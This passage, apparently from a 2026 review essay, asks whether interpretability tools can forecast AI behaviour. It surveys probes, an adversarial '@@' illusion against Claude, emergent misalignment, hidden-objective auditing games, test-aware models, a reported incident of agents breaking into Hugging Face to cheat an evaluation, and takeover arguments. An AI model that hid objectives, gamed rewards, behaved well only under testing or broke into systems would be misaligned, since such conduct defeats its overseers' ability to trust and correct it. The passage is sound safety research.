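| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The settings predicted behaviour better than the heads did if the researchers had already seen networks with the same settings. For networks with new settings, the heads still helped, but the settings were almost useless. Records of which caterpillars eat which plants are also useful mainly for cases like those already recorded.

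The last row of the table shows predictions based on attention statistics, such as how much weight a head put on the end of the string and how large its largest weight was. A standard statistical method made these predictions without any knowledge of brackets or running totals, and they were slightly better than the predictions from hierarchical heads. So the networks' internals contained useful information, but understanding what the heads were tracking did not improve the forecast.

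Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger networks that turn statements into questions. A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only moving the main auxiliary turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a grammatical question. Fifty-nine of the networks had a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of these networks mostly moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar ones.

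The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks mostly followed the second rule, so predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67% of the time. Predicting it only for networks with the head would have been right about 72% of the time, a modest improvement.

Neither test was strictly a forecast, but the scores in the table come from networks that played no part in building the predictors.

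### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Hierarchical heads predict the nested rule, but they don't always carry it out. Li and colleagues tested their role by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. This weakened the nested rule in networks whose heads detected violations on the unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads carried out the rule. In networks whose heads were sign-matching on those strings, it strengthened the rule, which means these heads had interfered with the rule they predicted.

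This result depends on sorting the heads by what they did on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. When the researchers sorted them by what they did on familiar strings, disabling attention tended to weaken the nested rule in networks with either type of head. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the unfamiliar ones. A correct description of what a head does in training may therefore be wrong for new inputs.

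Disabling attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. On unfamiliar strings, the effect was often large. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, where 1 would mean that one predicted the other perfectly. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup parts that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. Similarly, the crab circuits kept the same rhythm until heat or acid disrupted them.

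In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads barely changed the networks' behaviour on either kind of sentence. These heads helped predict the rule but had no detectable role in carrying it out.

### A leftover shortcut

Eighteen of the bracket networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket, and false otherwise. This shortcut would be right on only about 75% of familiar strings, because it accepts half of the false ones. The 18 networks were right on at least 99% of familiar strings, so they must have used a more accurate method there.

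Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training. Many one-layer networks seemed to rely on the first bracket before they learned the equal-count rule. The 18 networks may have learned to suppress the shortcut on familiar strings without losing it. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. None of the 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up using the shortcut. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not find the part of the network responsible.

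Leftover shortcuts are a serious problem for forecasters because ordinary tests don't reveal them. The absence of hierarchical heads correctly suggested that these networks would not follow the nested rule, but not that they would look only at the first bracket.

A forecaster who had watched the networks learn might at least have considered the shortcut. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue more generally that a science of AI should study how behaviours develop during training. They think most work on network mechanisms still describes finished models, and that researchers rarely predict before training what a model will do.

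### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each of a language model's answers was right. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it five kinds of task: completing sentences with a name, checking whether a price lies in a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following instructions.

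Their best method starts by finding where the model keeps an intermediate result. For example, given the prompt "Ana and Tom were at the station. Tom handed a ticket to", the model has to work out that the answer is the first name, Ana. In a similar prompt about Kim and Lee, the answer might be the second name, Lee. Researchers copy part of the internal state from the first prompt into the second. If the model now answers "Kim", that part probably encodes that the answer is the first name.

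Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to judge whether a model's answer to a new prompt is right. They copy the same part of the model's internal state on that prompt into its runs on several prompts it has already answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the copied information should produce, it is probably solving the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer to that prompt is probably right.

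They compared it with two common methods. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a probe on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would again score 0.5. The table shows the results for two of the tasks.

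| Test | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in dollars (familiar) | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices in lira (changed) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Usual names (familiar) | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names from another language (changed) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three for prices in dollars, but was not much better than guessing when the currency changed. It had probably learned a feature that correlated with right answers only in the familiar prompts. Across all the tasks, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten tests with changed prompts, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The score measures how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, so this does not mean that the model gave 13.84% more right answers or that the method made 13.84% more correct predictions.

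Huang and colleagues give good evidence that, when conditions change, features with a causal role in a model's answers are more dependable predictors of whether those answers are right. But some features in the model's early layers strongly affected its answers and still predicted poorly whether they were right, probably because the model computes these features correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

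The method also needs more information than a forecaster usually has, because it reads the model's internal state while the model is processing the new prompt. It could help catch wrong answers before anyone relies on them, but it can't predict errors on prompts that nobody has run yet. It works best when researchers already know how the model solves the task. It can predict that an answer will be wrong, but it doesn't predict what that answer will be.

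### An illusion for a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used their knowledge of a model's mechanism to find an input that would mislead it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. A person can see that a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, which vary in length.

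In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit.

The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains by combining the lengths of its tokens. It also estimates the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads compare these two estimates and attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several of these heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left. The model then compares that space with the length of the word it is about to write.

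A probe could read the character count from the model's internal state with a typical error of about 5 characters. To test whether the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the count for other positions in a line. The model's tendency to start a new line changed accordingly. When they removed the count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens.

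They then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In records of code changes, the heads sometimes attended to the marker `@@` instead of the previous line break. This suggested that `@@` might also draw their attention away from the line break in ordinary prose, where it isn't a marker. The researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. As they had expected, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

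Without the insertion, the model gave a new line a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters to find out whether any odd pair would have the same effect. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and a new line usually remained the model's top prediction. A few, including `@@`, `>>` and `||`, lowered it substantially, and most of these have a special use in code. Pairs that diverted the heads' attention more also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

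The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. The model seemed to judge the length of a line containing `@@` by the text after the marker.

The heads' behaviour in code led the researchers to try `@@`, one pair of characters out of thousands, whereas nothing had pointed biologists to the jewel beetle's beer bottle. However, `@@` was out of place but not new to the model, and the researchers found the other disruptive pairs by trial. Working out the mechanism also took a lot of effort. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and swaps of internal states and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

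### Does an explanation have to be causal to predict?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Suppose a probe predicts from a model's internal state whether the model will refuse a harmful request. This shows only that the state and the refusal are correlated. If changing the state changes how often the model refuses, the state affects refusals on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the same state will control refusals when someone invents a new way to trick the model.

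Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They accept that a method can be useful before anyone knows why it works, but object that its users then can't tell when it will stop working, as with the probe that failed when the currency changed.

Li and colleagues take the opposite view, which philosophers call instrumentalism. They care whether an account of a network makes correct predictions, not whether it describes the parts that produce the behaviour. They compare their work to genetics, where researchers have used correlations to link red hair to a person's response to painkillers.

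The bracket networks show that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. But Li and colleagues could identify the predictive features only because they had many similar networks and knew how these treated the unfamiliar strings. A company with one new model has no such collection. Even in the bracket study, the score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were unfamiliar, the kind of weakness Joshi and colleagues warn about.

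To predict how a single model will behave on unseen inputs, researchers have to distinguish between explanations that fit the familiar inputs equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One of its units becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The unit might stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the training text can't show which. If it stands for "doctor", the model will probably call a female doctor "he". Disabling the unit on familiar sentences would have the same effect either way, so a causal experiment could settle the question only if it included a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor.

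So neither side has a method that makes predictions reliable. Correlations can break down under new conditions, and so can ablation results, as the figure of 0.24 shows. It seems more important to test an explanation under conditions different from those in which researchers found it. Causal experiments help most when they separate explanations that make different predictions about the new input.

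Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards, and that attention patterns meet none of them. Their rating of attention patterns on prediction seems too harsh, since these patterns did predict the behaviour of unseen bracket networks, though nobody has shown that they can do the same for a large language model.

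Another test is whether an explanation of a model's internals predicts its mistakes. Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small set of connected parts that can produce the behaviour alone. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit may give the right answer where the full model gives a wrong one. Such a circuit may explain how the model can do the task, but it leaves out whatever caused the mistake, so a forecaster who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to answer correctly.

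### Olympiad problems with the numbers changed

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to make this kind of prediction about larger models, using difficult mathematics problems. Entrants get a problem that a model has solved correctly and have to predict whether it would still succeed on altered versions. For example, the organisers can change the side lengths in a geometry problem and calculate the new answer automatically. A model that solved the original by a sound method should usually solve the altered versions too, while one that relied on a shortcut may not.

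The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe that read the model's internal state at the end of the problem was right 58.37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on signs of uncertainty while the model worked through the problem was right 69.23% of the time. The results varied between parts of the data by about 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may have been little better than guessing. Both methods were only starting points for entrants to improve on, but the results suggest that success on bracket strings won't carry over easily.

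Entries to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* closed on 25 October 2026, and its website lists a workshop for 11 December. The organisers planned to score entries on 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. Cases that share a problem or a model are not independent, so a small lead over the uncertainty method would be weak evidence that reading a model's internals helps.

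## Can interpretability reveal what an AI system would choose when given new options?

The organisers of the mathematics competition can score each prediction because they can calculate the right answer to every altered problem, but nobody can calculate what a model would choose when given an option it has never had. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would copy itself to an outside computer if it could. To train a probe to predict this, researchers would need the internal states of models that had the chance and a record of which ones took it. If no model has had the chance, these examples don't exist. Researchers can stage the situation, but the model may behave differently when the chance is real.

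The nearest experiments use choices that are safe to offer, or goals that researchers planted themselves.

### Reading preferences from internal states

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two open models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let them choose which one to do. From the choices they calculated a score $\mu$ for each task, with higher scores for tasks the model tended to pick. They then trained a probe to estimate the score from the model's internal state $x$ just after it had read the task:

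$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the model's internal state. The further a task lies along it, the more likely the model should be to choose that task.

Gilg and colleagues imitated a new kind of option by leaving one topic out of the probe's training and then testing the probe on it. For Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between estimated and measured scores was 0.83, compared with 0.87 when training covered every topic. Probes that used a separate model's reading of the task text did worse, so Gemma's internal state seems to contain more than a description of the task. Changing that state along the probe's direction also changed Gemma's choices. It chose a task about 99% of the time when the researchers pushed that task up along the direction and the rival task down, and about 1% of the time when they did the reverse.

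The probe did much worse when a prompt made the model adopt a different persona, a consistent character with preferences of its own. With an "evil" persona, Gemma's preferences correlated at −0.15 with its usual ones. The original probe's estimates correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, which is better than assuming they hadn't changed but accounts for only about 6% of their variation. Testing the probe only on the usual persona would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the evil one.

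The probe also needs the model to read a description of the option, so somebody has to think of the option first, and they could then just ask the model to choose. The probe would be more useful if it revealed a preference that doesn't show in the model's answers, but these experiments couldn't test that because they judged the probe by whether it matched the model's own choices.

### Insecure code and a change of character

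Training can change a model's persona too, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model trained this way starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

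Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by chance, when Betley asked the model about its alignment while working on an unrelated experiment (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a pre-publication survey of experts showed the result was highly unexpected. This is better evidence of surprise than we have for most of the animal cases, because the experts gave their expectations before they knew the result.

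*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training and artificially strengthened each one. They called the feature with the most control over misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned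 models behave better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it is first trained on. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad answers, so training the model on bad answers strengthens that character, and the model starts to show the character's other behaviour too.

Later work on other models broadly supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in several open models, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested interventions on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing a small set of persona directions from its internal state throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to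 zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Researchers produced the behaviour by activating the mechanism directly, as with the mice that drank an opiate.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters, as well as moving it towards one bad character. If so, measuring only that movement would miss part of the change.

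Researchers knew before 2025 that language models could imitate many characters, and someone could have predicted emergent misalignment from this. But it was at least as reasonable to expect that a model trained on insecure code would just write insecure code. The persona account therefore explains Betley's result after the fact, though researchers can use it to predict the effects of other training data.

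### Forecasting the shift from training data

Chen and colleagues (2025) made forecasts of this kind in *Persona Vectors*. To find the vector for a trait such as "evil", they prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracted the average internal state in the second case from the average in the first. They could then compare a set of training answers with the answers the model would have given to the same questions:

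$$\Delta = \text{average of } (a_{\text{training}} - a_{\text{own}}) \cdot v.$$

Here $a$ is the model's internal state while it processes an answer, and $v$ is the persona vector. A large $\Delta$ for "evil" suggests that fine-tuning on the data will make the model more evil, and researchers can calculate $\Delta$ before they fine-tune. *Where is the Mind?* describes the vectors as both predicting and controlling the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

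*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of one model's initial training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished model. But a vector predicts a general tendency, not a particular choice, and only for a trait that researchers have chosen to measure.

A single feature can also give an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data. Their behavioural tests found no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity correctly predicted the effect of adding more bad data, but it is unclear whether the model trained on 5% bad data was itself dangerous. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on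 the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Researchers can make similar forecasts from behaviour alone. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same fault appeared in others. If $p_1$ is the rate in the training subject and $p_2$ the rate in another subject, they found that

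$$\Phi^{-1}(p_2) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose, for example, that $\alpha$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should then give them to about 16% of questions about home repairs, and one that does so for 84% of medical questions should do so for about 31%.

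Roughly the same line often fit all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. So two years after emergent misalignment surprised the experts, researchers could predict its extent fairly well without looking inside the model.

As with the bracket networks, these records became less reliable when the training method changed. When researchers updated only the last few layers of a model, unsafe behaviour spread less for the same rate of unsafe answers in the training subject, so the line for ordinary fine-tuning would have overestimated the spread. Flattery spread equally well under both methods, which no one would have expected from the results for unsafe answers.

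### Searching for a hidden objective

The forecasts so far concern traits that researchers were already looking for, but a model might also have a goal that nobody suspects. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

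Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the game doesn't show how much they would have achieved with the internals alone.

The objective extended beyond the cases used in training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the researchers left five quirks out of the training stage that rewarded the model for exploiting quirks, as Marks's team had. The model had only read about those five, but it exploited them anyway. A forecaster could have predicted this behaviour from the model's objective, but not from a list of its known habits.

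How well the objective generalised depended on the training method. The model exploited the new quirks after learning from pairs of better and worse answers, but generalised less well after learning only to imitate good answers. The replication also found a single internal feature that was active when the model exploited several quirks, including unnecessary decimal places and irrelevant film recommendations. This suggests one mechanism linked them. But the researchers already knew the model's objective, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

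A larger test was less favourable to internal tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which worked without access to the models' internals. That tool used another model to write many opening passages for the investigated model to continue.

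Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. For those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on demonstrations. Some tools gave useful evidence when tested separately, but the agent often failed to use them or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

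If a behaviour appears only in rare situations, the agent also has to guess what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that avoids this guesswork by fine-tuning a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed dataset, which can bring out a hidden behaviour without the trigger. The method has worked in controlled settings so far, and researchers still need to compare it with other auditing methods.

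### Tools that describe but don't predict

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tested whether interpretability tools help to predict what would change it. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code with inputs named "max" and "min" could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

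The researchers gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit of this kind, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal state. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested. The tools also didn't help when the researchers used agents from other companies, or when they had another AI system search overnight for better ways to use the tools.

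One of the tools was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains information about the state. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

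The tool may help find hidden behaviours but not predict the effects of edits because a clue can be enough to find a behaviour, while prediction requires knowing what causes what. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

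The researchers limited the tools to reading the model's internal state, because an agent that could alter the model might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore weak evidence about causal methods. They improved predictions by training models to forecast how edits would change their own answers, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompts not used in this training. It is much less certain to carry over to an action that a model has never been able to take.

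### Where the comparison with animals holds and fails

Developers can copy a model, put every copy in the same situation and change one part at a time. The experiments that added and removed persona directions relied on this. No observer of evolution had these advantages. The aliens in the ice cream argument could only watch, and a biologist can observe a particular turtle hatchling's first trip down the beach only once.

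A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, a disadvantage for forecasters that has no close parallel in the animal cases. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it didn't say so. If a model behaves well only in tests, running more of them will make a forecaster more confident in the wrong prediction that it will behave well elsewhere.

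Making tests more realistic is difficult. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily automated tests for cheating can be told apart from real use. Giving the testing system real instructions, tools and code raised its realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the models cheated. The models may not have been adjusting their behaviour to the test, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

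A model's options can also grow with its abilities. When a hatchling encounters a street lamp, its surroundings are new, but the animal is the same as its ancestors. A more capable model has options that earlier versions could not have used, and the training that made it more capable may also have changed its preferences. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A weaker model might have been just as inclined to cheat but unable to do this, so observing it would not have revealed how far it would go to cheat.

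Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the central difficulty. Developers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to overpower people, but the methods have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers can correct problems as they appear. They also point out that millions of people already use AI in situations outside its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

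Intermediate stages should help, since each gives developers new choices to observe, but only to the extent that the choices at one stage resemble those at the next. Everyday use is good evidence of how a model chooses among the options users normally give it, but those options seldom include a realistic chance to seize power.

### Hopes and doubts in late 2026

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

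Part of the reason is that complete explanations have proved difficult. The need for tools that work now has also grown, because the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal states into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Most of this work aims to catch bad behaviour as it happens or find its cause afterwards, though Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

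Others are more hopeful about understanding models fully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly, after many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He attributes much of the evidence for that conclusion to ordinary flaws in an early image model, and reports that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of a better-designed model are easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he presents his account as a working hypothesis.

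If he is right, researchers will have a much better list of the model's parts. To predict a choice, they would still have to work out how those parts interact when the model gets a new option, and the prediction could be wrong even if every neuron were labeled correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute is more cautious about current tools, warning in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.
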